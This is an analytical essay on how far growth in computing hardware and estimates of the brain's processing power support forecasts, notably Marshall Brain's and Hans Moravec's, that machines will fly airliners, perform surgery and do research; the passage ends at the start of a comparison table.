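# From faster computers to machines that fly airliners, operate on patients and do research: how far the hardware trend supports the forecast

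## The argument from faster computers to skilled machines

Computers have grown faster and cheaper at a fairly regular rate for more than half a century. Since the 1980s, a number of engineers and writers have used this trend to forecast when machines will take over work that now requires a trained person. They project the growth of computing power, estimate how much of it a human skill requires, and find the year when computers will have that much. The best known are the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI progress keeps pace with researchers' access to faster hardware. He expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040, and Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's processing power by around 2020. The Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how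 soon* presents the two forecasts together.

*Compute* means the amount of calculation a computer does or can do. Engineers count it in operations, or in operations per second when they mean a speed. Older forecasts use MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is a single elementary step such as adding two whole numbers. AI researchers now mostly use the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers and so measures an amount rather than a speed. Instructions can't be converted exactly into FLOP, because chips differ in how much work they do per instruction. *Moore's law* is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. *Extrapolation* means extending a past trend to times for which nobody has data.

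With those terms the inference comes to four steps:

1. The compute that a fixed sum of money buys grows at a known rate.
2. A job needs a certain amount of compute. Forecasters usually take the human brain as the measure, on the ground that a person does the job with one.
3. The rising line of supply crosses the level line of need at a date.
4. From about that date on, machines do the job.

*HEPP human equivalent processing power*, on the Foresight Institute's site, states the first three in one sentence. Its writer, who also wrote the book *Beyond AI*, had predicted how much processing power an AI would need and how long it would take to get it if Moore's law held.

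If a machine now runs at speed *C*, the job needs speed *N*, and speed doubles every *D* years, the crossing date is *D* × log₂(*N*/*C*) years away. A thousandfold gap is almost exactly ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That is 20 years if each doubling takes two years, and 15 if each takes 18 months. Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the gap, large errors in *N* change the date much less than proportionally. Someone who underestimates the job's needs by a factor of ten is off by 3.3 doublings, or less than seven years at the slower rate. A forecaster can therefore be quite wrong about the brain and still be near the right decade, provided the doubling continues. This tolerance for error doesn't extend to step four, which contains no number.

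### Marshall Brain's version

Marshall Brain (1961–2024) was an American writer who founded the website HowStuffWorks. He is a useful example because he showed his arithmetic and named particular jobs and years. He also wanted every American to receive $25,000 a year once robots had taken the work.

The fullest statement of this argument is Brain's *Why is this happening?* (2015), a chapter of his book *The Second Intelligent Species*. He begins with a series of Intel processors.

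| Year | Processor | Clock speed | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 4004 | 108 kHz | 2,300 |
| 1981 | 8088, in the first IBM PC | 4.7 MHz | nearly 30,000 |
| 1993 | Pentium | 60 MHz | over 3 million |
| 2000 | Pentium 4 | 1.5 GHz | 42 million |
| 2015 | Core i7 4790K | 4 GHz | 1.4 billion |

Clock speed is the number of ticks per second at which a chip works, and extra transistors let it do more per tick. The 8088 took about 80 ticks to multiply two whole numbers, while the 2015 chip could multiply up to eight decimal numbers in one tick. Brain credits the growth in chip power to both faster clocks and more transistors, and says a 2002 processor was 10,000 times as fast as a 1982 one. Clock speed rose only 2.6-fold from 2000 to 2015, and he attributes the remaining gains to chips that run eight streams of instructions at once and include a graphics processor.

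For the future he assumes a rounder, more cautious growth rate of a thousandfold every 20 years. Starting from 2000, a home computer would then perform about one trillion operations per second in 2020 and one quadrillion (10¹⁵) in 2040. He also puts the human brain at one quadrillion operations per second, so by his estimate a $1,000 computer would match the brain's processing power around 2040. He gives no derivation for the brain figure, which is ten times the 100 million MIPS that Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998) gives.

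Brain's figures support a crossing in 2028 as well as 2040, depending on which 2015 machine one starts from. He remarks that a desktop machine with a good graphics processor already exceeded 10 trillion operations per second when he wrote. Reaching the crossing from there required a hundredfold increase, which takes about 13 years at his rate of growth. Elsewhere in the chapter he puts the crossing "within 20 years or so", which from 2015 means about 2035.

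He had made nearly the same calculation in *Robotic Nation*, the first of a series of essays from 2003. That version assumed a 2020 machine running at 10 trillion operations per second. A thousandfold increase by 2040 would bring it to 10 quadrillion, ten times what he thought a brain needed, but he still gave 2040 as the date for matching the brain. In 2015 he cut the 2020 figure to one trillion, so the same increase gave one quadrillion in 2040, which matched his estimate for the brain.

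Another revision bears on the fourth step. In the 2003 essay, Brain wrote that robots lacked "brainpower", and that by 2030 there would be more silicon brainpower than anyone knew what to do with. The 2015 chapter repeats the passage but says that robots lack "things like vision and general intelligence". The remedy is still silicon brainpower. A reader would want him to argue that a shortage of vision or general intelligence is a shortage of compute.

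### From speed to skill

Brain argued mainly by analogy with chess. He wrote the answers in *Robotic Nation FAQ* around 2003 and 2004, and posted it in its present form in 2020. In it, he says that a lack of processing power and memory had been holding smart robots back. People had predicted for decades that computers would never beat humans at chess, he says, and computers kept losing until they had enough processing power, after which winning was "trivial". He expected the same to happen in the job market between 2030 and 2040.

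Brain's *Relax, Wage Slaves* (2003), a newspaper-length commentary, has the shortest form of the argument. It predicts that if speed and memory keep doubling every 18 months, a desktop machine will have "capabilities equal to that of the human brain" by about 2040. This infers ability from speed, and the only connecting step the commentary gives is "a handful of breakthroughs", mentioned a few lines later.

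In the 2003 essay, Brain divided the problem of robot vision into processing power and algorithms. He expected Moore's law to provide enough processing power within 20 to 30 years. He admitted that the algorithms were not yet good, but predicted significant progress on them over the next 20 years. He supported the hardware forecast with a table of processors but had no comparable series for algorithms.

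Moravec's version also assumes that robot bodies are good enough. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, he held that mechanical arms adequate for manual work already existed and that the missing part was the computer. If that is right, compute is the only scarce input, and the hardware trend determines when skilled machines arrive. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on Moravec's 1998 paper, wrote that if progress in a field of AI depends on knowledge, there is no particular reason to expect ability in that field to follow the available processing power (Hanson and Moravec 1998). So the two sides can accept the same hardware trend, and even the same estimate of the brain's processing power, and still disagree about what machines will be able to do once computers match it.

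### Pilots, surgeons and scientists

Brain's most specific forecast concerns airline pilots. In *Robots-in-2015* (2003), the second essay of the series, he supposes that in 2015 one airline automates its cockpits completely and dismisses its pilots. Senior pilots could earn up to $250,000 a year, so dismissing them lets the airline undercut its rivals, and it no longer has to schedule flights around crew availability. Competition forces the other airlines to follow, and within a few years the 66,000 members of the Air Line Pilots Association are out of work. Brain introduces the scenario with "Let's say", but a few paragraphs later, when he turns to shops, he states without qualification that in 2015 the airlines "are laying off all of their pilots". He treats 2003 as the present in the essay and cited it on his blog, Robotic Nation (2003), on 19 August of that year, so he was looking about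 twelve years ahead.

Brain dates the replacement of pilots to 2015, rather than the 2040 that the brain calculation points to. He explains in the first essay that autopilots were already in the cockpit, and that radar gave aircraft a kind of vision without the image recognition that robots on the ground would need. In effect, he treats step two as nearly satisfied for this job, and he gives no compute figure for it. The nearest thing to a measurement is a July 2004 blog remark in Robotic Nation (2004) that autopilots had brought the world "75% of the way there".

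Brain's reasons for the last step are economic. Pilots are expensive and make mistakes, and airlines compete on price. The essay's passage on pilots doesn't mention aviation regulators and treats the decision as the airline's. On his blog, Brain expected that in 20 or 30 years the law would no longer allow people to fly planes, because they would be too dangerous compared with machines. He came closer to the question of whether pilotless aircraft would be allowed to fly in June 2004, on the page headed *Evolution Robotics releases v3.0* (2004), where he discussed a NASA project to let robotic and piloted aircraft share civil airspace by 2008. He called this a "necessary step" towards airliners without pilots and noted that no robotic planes were flying in commercial airspace at the time. In his 2015 book, pilots still had their jobs, and Brain now expected truck drivers to be replaced first,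 with pilots following "soon".

On the same June 2004 page, Brain cites a news story about operations on the wrong leg and concludes that patients, insurers and hospital lawyers would all want human surgeons out of the operating room. He gives no date and doesn't estimate how much compute an operation takes. He says less about scientists. The web version of the first essay includes "robotic scientists" in a list of future workers. In *The Rise of the Second Intelligent Species*, another chapter of the 2015 book, he expects descendants of Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, to move into medicine, law and academic research. He also imagines a robotic researcher that starts up a thousand artificial brains on rented computers, rewires them and watches what happens.

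### Capability, reliability, authorization

Step four does not distinguish between several meanings of "machines do the job." *Capability* is what a system can do at least some of the time under test conditions. *Reliability* is how rarely it fails over many uses in real conditions. *Authorization* is a regulator's permission to do the job without a human in charge.

The gap between capability and reliability is easy to underrate. Suppose a program lands an aircraft successfully 999 times in 1,000. It would look finished in a demonstration, but an airline that made 1,000 landings a day with it would average one failed landing a day. Establishing reliability therefore takes many more trials than demonstrating capability, and the rarer the failures are, the more trials it takes. Authorization is a separate legal decision made by people, who may refuse it to a reliable machine or attach conditions.

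Brain considered failure at least once. Robotic Nation (2004), in a February blog passage told as a story from the future, describes airliners that have no human pilots by 2015 and carry a second system beside the autopilot. The second system compares the plane's satellite position with a detailed map of the ground and buildings. If the autopilot steers towards a building, the second system shuts it off and radios for help. This is a sensible design for reliability, but Brain doesn't estimate how often either system would fail.

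*Autonomy* also needs a definition, because some machines called robots have none. A system is autonomous in a task when no human controls its actions, whether or not a human watches. An autopilot that holds a course is therefore autonomous even while two pilots watch it. In August 2003, Brain collected examples of medical robots in Robotic Nation. One at Johns Hopkins had a screen and a camera, and a doctor talked and listened through it remotely. Another, the da Vinci, helped surgeons attach a pacemaker electrode to the heart. Neither machine did a doctor's job autonomously, as the forecast requires.

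A machine can do a task without anyone losing their job. In Salon's *Welcome to the machine?* (2003), a profile of Brain, retail specialists said that supermarkets with self-checkout machines were moving cashiers to other parts of the store. One consultant said that the Kroger chain had installed over 5,000 machines without displacing a single worker. A forecast of job losses can therefore be wrong even if the machines develop as predicted.

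### Why these three jobs

Flying an airliner, operating on a patient and doing scientific research test different parts of the argument. Flying is heavily regulated physical work, and automation already did much of it when Brain wrote. The machine's capability is therefore less in doubt than in surgery or research, and the hard questions are how rarely it fails and who will let it fly without a human pilot.

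Surgery is physical too, but while two aircraft of the same model behave almost identically, no two patients have quite the same anatomy, and soft tissue shifts and bleeds as the surgeon cuts it. A surgical machine therefore has to see and handle tissue that is different in every operation. This makes surgery the hardest test of Moravec's premise that the machine's body is ready and only the computer is missing.

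Scientists already do much of their research on computers. Analysing data, writing programs and proving theorems require no robot arm, and no regulator has to license the results before others can use them, though laboratory and clinical work are different. If more compute leads to more skill in any field, it should face the fewest obstacles in computer-based research.

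## How fast computing has grown since the 1980s, and which curve to extend

The first step of the argument requires a growth rate for compute, and there are several to choose from. Transistor counts, clock speeds, processor speeds, prices and the size of the largest machines have all changed exponentially for long periods, but at different rates, and some slowed sharply about twenty years ago. Extending "the trend" from 1985 to 2025 gives a factor of 65,000 or 100 million, depending on the rate chosen.

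Moore's law has had more than one version. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, plotted the number of components on a chip and projected that it would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the period to two years. The popular figure of 18 months comes from his Intel colleague David House, who was estimating speed and so allowed for faster clocks as well as more transistors. The 18-month doubling that Brain used in 2003 therefore depended on clocks continuing to speed up.

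Transistor counts in Brain's table doubled 19 times between 1971 and 2015, or once every 2.3 years. That is slightly slower than Moore's two-year doubling, and the difference compounds over decades. By 2018 chips held about a fifteenth as many transistors as Moore's rate implied. Transistor counts did keep rising, however, unlike clock speed.

### Why smaller transistors ran faster, and why that ended

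In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter. The power a chip uses depends on how often its transistors switch and how much energy each switch takes. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore’s Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, gives the relation as *f* × *C* × *V*², where *f* is the clock frequency, *V* is the voltage and *C* is the capacitance, the amount of charge the circuit stores per volt. Dennard scaling then works like this:

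1. Engineers reduce every dimension of the transistor to about 0.7 of its old size. Each one takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip.
2. Capacitance and voltage also fall to about 0.7 of their old values. The energy per switch, *C* × *V*², falls to 0.7³, or about 0.35, so the same energy drives roughly 2.8 times as many switches.
3. Twice as many transistors account for a factor of 2 out of that 2.8. The remaining 1.4 can go into a faster clock, and total power stays the same.

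Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* estimates that doubling the number of transistors also let a processor do about 1.4 times as much per clock cycle. Combined with a clock 1.4 times as fast, this doubled performance every two or three years at constant power.

The scheme failed because the supply voltage could not keep falling. A transistor switches on above a threshold voltage, and designers who lower the supply voltage must also lower the threshold to maintain speed. A transistor with a low threshold leaks current even when it is off. Horowitz (2014) explains that by the early 2000s leakage was too large for designers to lower the threshold further. Processors had also reached about 100 watts, which is roughly what a cheap heatsink and a fan quiet enough for an office can remove. According to figures from Gustavus Adolphus College, each generation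 after that improved energy efficiency only twofold instead of 2.8-fold. Doubling the number of transistors used up that gain, leaving none for raising the clock speed.

The effect is clear in clock speeds, which grew about 35% a year between the 8088 of the first IBM PC and the Pentium 4 of 2000, but only 7% a year from 2000 to 2015. *CPU DB*, a database of processors by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, gives the top speed of Intel's 4004 of 1971 as 740 kHz, not the 108 kHz in Brain's table.

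Growth in speed on real programs also slowed. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) used the SPEC benchmarks, sets of standard programs that testers time, to track computers running a single stream of instructions. Performance rose by more than 50% a year until about 2004 and much more slowly afterwards. By 2018 the annual gain was down to a few percent. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plots 9,161 results from 2017 to 2024 and still finds improvement without faster clocks. But the fitted line is straight, so scores rise by a fixed number of points each year rather than by a fixed percentage, as they would in an exponential trend.

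Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) contains a chart of clock speed that runs to 2016. The values from 2001 onwards come from the 2002 edition of an industry roadmap, according to the source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*. Most of the last 15 years on the chart were therefore forecasts that the semiconductor industry made just before clock speeds stopped rising.

### More processors instead of faster ones

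Designers still got more transistors with each generation, and from the mid-2000s they used them to add cores, each a complete processor. Horowitz notes that "performance" then came to mean throughput, the total work a chip does per second, which kept rising. Hennessy puts the improvement over 40 years at 1.4-fold a year, or about a millionfold in total. Faster clocks contributed a factor of about 1,300, more instructions per clock tick 10 to 20, wider data paths about 4, and the move from one core to 32 cores a factor of 32. That last factor raises throughput but does not speed up a program that can use only one core.

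A program can use extra cores only to the extent that its work can be divided among them, a limit that the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967. If a fraction *s* of the work has to run in sequence and the rest is spread evenly over *n* cores, the program runs 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*) times as fast as on one core. With 1% of the work in sequence, 64 cores give a 39-fold speedup, and the speedup stays below 100-fold however many cores are added.

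Neural networks, the programs behind current AI, largely avoid this limit. They spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, and thousands of those multiplications don't depend on one another. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally built to draw images, can do many of them at once on small units. Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues (2019) collected data on more than 4,000 processors and found that GPU performance was still climbing. This was partly because manufacturers let GPUs use more power. An AI chip now draws about 1,000 watts, ten times the limit that stopped the desktop processor, and gives off more heat than an office machine can tolerate.

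For AI chips, the growth rate depends on the number format. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that performance grew 36% a year with the format held at 16 bits per number. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that machine learning performance per chip has grown about 60% a year since 2015. Chips can do more operations per second when they use shorter, less precise numbers, which probably explains much of the difference.

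Performance has grown even faster in systems that connect chips together. The TOP500 project ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations, a test called Linpack. When the list began in 1993, the leader performed about 60 billion operations per second. In June 2026, the Chinese machine LineShine ranked first with 2.198 quintillion (TOP500, 2026). Top performance therefore doubled about 25 times in 33 years, or once every 16 months. Scores are much lower on a second test that depends more on moving data through memory. El Capitan, the leader in late 2025, reached 1,809 petaflop/s (quadrillion operations per second) on Linpack but 17.41 on the second test, less than 1% as much (TOP500's *HPCG*, 2025). Japan's Fugaku ranked only seventh on Linpack but scored within 10% of El Capitan on the second test.

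Clusters built for AI have grown faster still. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter article on an Epoch AI study, reports that the performance of leading systems grows 2.5-fold a year. Training compute, the total calculation used to produce a model, is growing fastest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that it has risen fivefold a year since 2020 for the largest language models.

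### What a dollar buys

The hardware argument starts with what a fixed sum of money buys, so price-performance is the curve that fits it best. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001) provides the longest series, comparing 107 devices from mechanical calculators to personal computers. No single test runs on both a Burroughs adding machine and a Pentium, so Nordhaus spliced several measures into a common unit based on simple arithmetic. From 1940 to 2001, performance grew an average of 55% a year, doubling about every 19 months. Estimates for the earliest machines differ by up to a factor of three, which is small compared with a total gain of several hundred billion-fold.

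Progress since then looks somewhat slower, though estimates vary. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for GPUs typical of machine learning research and every 2.95 years for the top GPUs at any given time. Its 2026 overview gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s. For AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, it calculates growth of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

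That last figure weights each operation by the number of bits involved, so merely using shorter numbers does not count as progress. But it relies on the peak speeds in manufacturers' specifications, and the National Research Council described a peak rate as "a computer's speed when it is doing nothing". It also covers a short period, and prices barely improved until mid-2024, when buyers began moving to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips.

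| Curve | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per processor | 1971–2015 | 1.35× | 2.3 years | Brain's table |
| Clock speed | 1981–2000 | 1.35× | 2.3 years | Brain's table |
| Clock speed | 2000–2015 | 1.07× | 10.6 years | Brain's table |
| Speed on a single stream of instructions | about 1985–2004 | over 1.5× | under 1.7 years | National Research Council |
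| Performance per dollar, all computers | 1940–2001 | 1.55× | 1.6 years | Nordhaus |
| Performance per dollar, AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Speed of an AI chip | since 2015 | 1.6× | 1.5 years | Epoch AI |
| Fastest supercomputer | 1993–2026 | 1.7× | 1.3 years | TOP500 |
| Leading AI clusters | 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 9 months | Superintelligence |
| Training compute, largest language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |

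Small differences in doubling time become enormous over a forecaster's horizon. Over 40 years, compute that doubles every *D* years grows by a factor of 2^(40/*D*):

| Doubling time | Doublings, 1985–2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 26.7 | about 100 million |
| 24 months | 20 | about 1 million |
| 30 months | 16 | about 65,000 |

Each row comes from a respectable source. The National Research Council wrote in 2011 that by some measures performance had improved tenfold every five years for two decades, which means it doubled every 18 months. Hennessy's rate of 1.4-fold a year means doubling about every 24 months, and Epoch AI's long-run figure for AI chips is 30 months. A person in 1985 who assumed doubling every 18 months when the correct figure was 30 would have overestimated the hardware performance of 2025 by a factor of 1,600.

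The choice of growth rate changes the forecast date less than it changes the forecast amount of computing, but the effect on the date is still large. A millionfold gap would take 30 years to close at the fastest of these rates and 50 at the slowest. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion, while a tenfold error in estimating how much computing is needed to match the brain shifts the date by the same number of years however large the gap is.

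### Better chips and bigger budgets

The steepest curves in the table reflect both better chip performance per dollar and higher spending. Epoch AI's sales data show the two effects separately. In 2025 dollars, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on the AI chips it tracks in the first quarter of 2023, and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Spending therefore rose 16-fold, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Together, these increases multiplied the compute sold per quarter by about 40, and spending accounts for three quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

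Training runs show a similar split. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year and the compute used rises fivefold, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year as it did the year before. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centre power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, which means most of the growth came from installing more hardware.

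Budgets can't keep growing like this for decades. Chip spending in that data rose about 2.7-fold a year and ended 2025 at an annual rate of $240 billion. Six more years at that pace would bring annual purchases of AI chips to about the size of the world economy, which is somewhat over $100 trillion, so growth has to slow well before then. Growth in the compute of newly sold chips has already slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

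Spending is better treated as a large one-time addition to the hardware trend. If AI chips eventually took a tenth of world output, which would be extraordinary, spending on them could rise about 40-fold from its late-2025 level. That is 5.4 doublings, equivalent to about nine years of price-performance progress at the recent rate. A forecast for 2030 can reasonably include several years of rapidly growing budgets, but a forecast for 2045 that extends the fivefold growth of training compute assumes money that won't exist.

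### The limits in 2025 and 2026

Memory was probably the tightest constraint on AI chip production at the end of 2025. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly, and a special packaging process to join the parts. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips consumed over 90% of the world's supply of each in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor silicon. Makers of AI chips could in principle outbid phone makers for more silicon, but with so little memory and packaging left to buy, further growth requires new factories. These are being built, and packaging capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later.

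Shrinking transistors has also become expensive. In 2011 the National Research Council warned that the next generation of manufacturing, which prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, would leave very few companies able to make the most advanced chips. That is roughly what happened, as ASML is now the only maker of the machines and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. The price of Nvidia's flagship chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022. But the 2022 chip did 17 times as much computation per dollar, so higher chip prices had not yet stopped computation from getting cheaper.

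One source of that improvement, storing numbers in fewer bits, is almost used up. AI developers found that their models work with much less precise numbers, and common formats shrank from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so going from 32 bits to 4 makes it about eight times as fast. Epoch AI sees little or no room to reduce the number of bits further.

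Electricity limits the total amount of hardware more than the quality of each chip. AI data centres had a power capacity in the tens of gigawatts by late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State, and building one that draws a gigawatt takes about two years. Chips are becoming more efficient, but Epoch AI's overview gives conflicting rates of 40% a year and a doubling every 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. In its example of two Nvidia chips, performance per watt tripled from 2020 to 2024, or about 32% a year. Efficiency and price-performance have improved at a similar pace, so a dollar spent on chips still requires about as many watts as before, and a tenfold rise in spending raises power demand about tenfold.

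### Will the hardware keep improving?

The case for a slowdown starts with a physical limit. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues wrote in *There's plenty of room at the Top* (*Science*, 2020) that silicon transistors cannot get much smaller, and they looked to software, algorithms and chip design for further gains. They expected those gains to be substantial but, as another version of the abstract puts it, "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". Smaller transistors made nearly every program faster, whereas a specialised chip helps only the programs that suit it, and designers can specialise a chip for a given task only so far. Much of the recent progress in AI chips came from these sources, along with lower precision and higher power.

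Those who expect the trend to continue point to its record. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. That period includes the end of Dennard scaling, which ended the rapid rise in clock speeds but barely affected the growth of compute per dollar. Designers may also still have room to improve aspects of performance that peak speed doesn't measure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year while their computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure accounts for memory and communication between chips.

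Kurzweil makes the stronger claim that exponential growth continued throughout the 20th century, across several changes of technology, and so should continue after silicon scaling ends. Nordhaus's data fit this claim poorly, because he found only about a tenfold improvement in the century before the Second World War, then a sharp acceleration around the war. An average growth rate for the whole 20th century hides that acceleration, and since the rate has changed so much once, it could change again.

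Optimists and pessimists are closer on hardware than their conclusions suggest. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, the pessimists Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) expected hardware to improve by no more than about 100-fold in 15 years, or 36% a year. At 49% a year, the improvement would be about 400-fold, which is two more doublings. That difference shifts the date when a machine reaches a given amount of compute per dollar by three to five years. The data from 2023 to 2025 don't settle which rate is right, because Epoch AI's confidence interval extends down to 36%.

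## Estimating the compute a job needs from the human brain

To get a date from a growth rate for compute, forecasters also need to know how much compute the job requires. Nobody had measured what flying or surgery alone requires, so forecasters from Moravec onwards used an estimate for the whole human brain. This is an upper limit, because a person doing the job uses at most the whole brain, but it holds only if the program uses its operations about as efficiently as the brain does. Most of the argument over these estimates is about that condition.

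### Moravec's retina calculation

The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, gave Moravec an exchange rate between nerve tissue and computer instructions. Biologists understand it better than most of the brain, and roboticists had already written programs that do similar work. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, reasons as follows:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each one signals edges (boundaries between light and dark) and motion in its own small patch of the image.
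2. The retina processes about ten such images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program spends about 100 instructions on one comparable detection.
4. Ten million detections at 100 instructions each come to a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
5. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS. That is 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

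Moravec knew the figure of 100 instructions from years of programming robots. The extrapolation from retina to brain is much weaker, because it assumes that all brain tissue computes as densely as the retina does. The size ratio is also imprecise. He describes a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which implies only that a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is at least 30,000 times as large. In Scientific American he later used a wider retina but counted only the tenth of a millimetre of its thickness that processes images. That gave a ratio of 75,000 by weight, and he rounded the resulting estimate to the same 100 million MIPS.

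The figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it comes to only 1,000 instructions a second for each, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

Moravec checked his brain estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's speed was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded as plausible, so the check rules out only estimates that are very far off.

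### How the estimate and the date moved

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recounts how his forecast had changed since the early 1970s. The last row of the table comes from his Scientific American article.

| When | Brain's speed, operations per second | How he got it | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Switching operations in the brain | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
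| Late 1970s | 10¹² | As before | A supercomputer, with funding like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled by volume | A $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| 2008 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled by weight | A typical PC | 2028 to 2038 |

His estimate of the brain's computing power rose 100-fold, which is fewer than seven doublings. Over the same period, the price he expected anyone to pay fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, which is more than 20 doublings. Most of the delay in his forecast therefore came from assuming a smaller budget rather than from raising his estimate of the brain.

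He chose $1,000 because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, considered that threshold far too low. A $1,000 artificial brain that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour. A machine that replaced a $50-an-hour worker and ran for three years would be worth around $1 million. Paying that much instead of $1,000 brings the date forward by ten doublings.

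The 2008 revision had a different cause, a slower assumed rate of hardware improvement. A typical PC then ran at about 10,000 MIPS, which was 10,000 times too slow, or 13.3 doublings short. Ten years earlier Moravec had seen performance doubling every year, and at that rate PCs would have closed the gap by about 2021. In 2008 he allowed 20 or 30 years, which implies a doubling every 18 to 27 months.

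### Other ways to count

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina is typical of brain tissue. The retina has to be flat, whereas the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more per unit of volume. He also estimated the brain's computing power from its wiring. About 10⁸ small groups of neurons, each linked to 1% of the others, have 10¹⁴ links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction, the brain performs 10¹⁶ instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

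Sandberg also pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by that ratio would lower Moravec's estimate 10- to 100-fold, although Sandberg took it to mean that the estimate was too low. Moravec replied that volume is the better guide, because evolution can produce one large neuron or two small ones from the same resources. He conceded that the retina might be denser or less dense than average, so his estimate could be too high or too low.

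In 2005, Kurzweil estimated that a machine would need 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do what the brain does. Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in 2008 what it would take to simulate a brain in detail, which is a harder task. Grace gives their figures as 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for a network that tracks the firing of neurons, 10²² if the simulation includes the cells' electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ if it also includes their chemistry.

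The most thorough attempt is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He compared four methods:

- modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do
- scaling up from a part whose function computers can already imitate, as Moravec did
- working out from the brain's energy supply how much computation physics allows
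- using the rate at which parts of the brain communicate

He gave most weight to the first, in which the answer depends strongly on how detailed the neuron model is. If a neuron's decision to fire takes one operation every 10 milliseconds, 100 billion neurons need 10¹³ FLOP per second. A popular simplified neuron model takes 13 operations per millisecond, which brings the total to about 10¹⁵. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane, bring it to about 10¹⁷. Researchers have also trained a neural network to imitate a very detailed model of one neuron, and running such a network for every neuron in the brain would take about 10²¹.

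Carlsmith judged the Hodgkin-Huxley equations more detailed than the task requires and settled on a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain's abilities requires more than 10²¹. He gave little weight to the retina method, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. He also warned that neuroscientists have no consensus and that the experts willing to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

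### What an error in the estimate costs

If the estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000, computers would reach the required compute ten doublings, or 15 to 20 years, later than forecast. Carlsmith's range alone spans a factor of 10,000, which corresponds to 20 to 27 years.

The next table puts the estimates on one scale. It assumes a doubling every two years, starting from the Nvidia V100, a chip Carlsmith cites that performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and cost about $10,000 in 2020. For Moravec's figure, the table uses Grace's conversion from instructions to FLOP.

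| Estimate | FLOP per second | $1,000 buys it in | $1 million buys it in |
|---|---|---|---|
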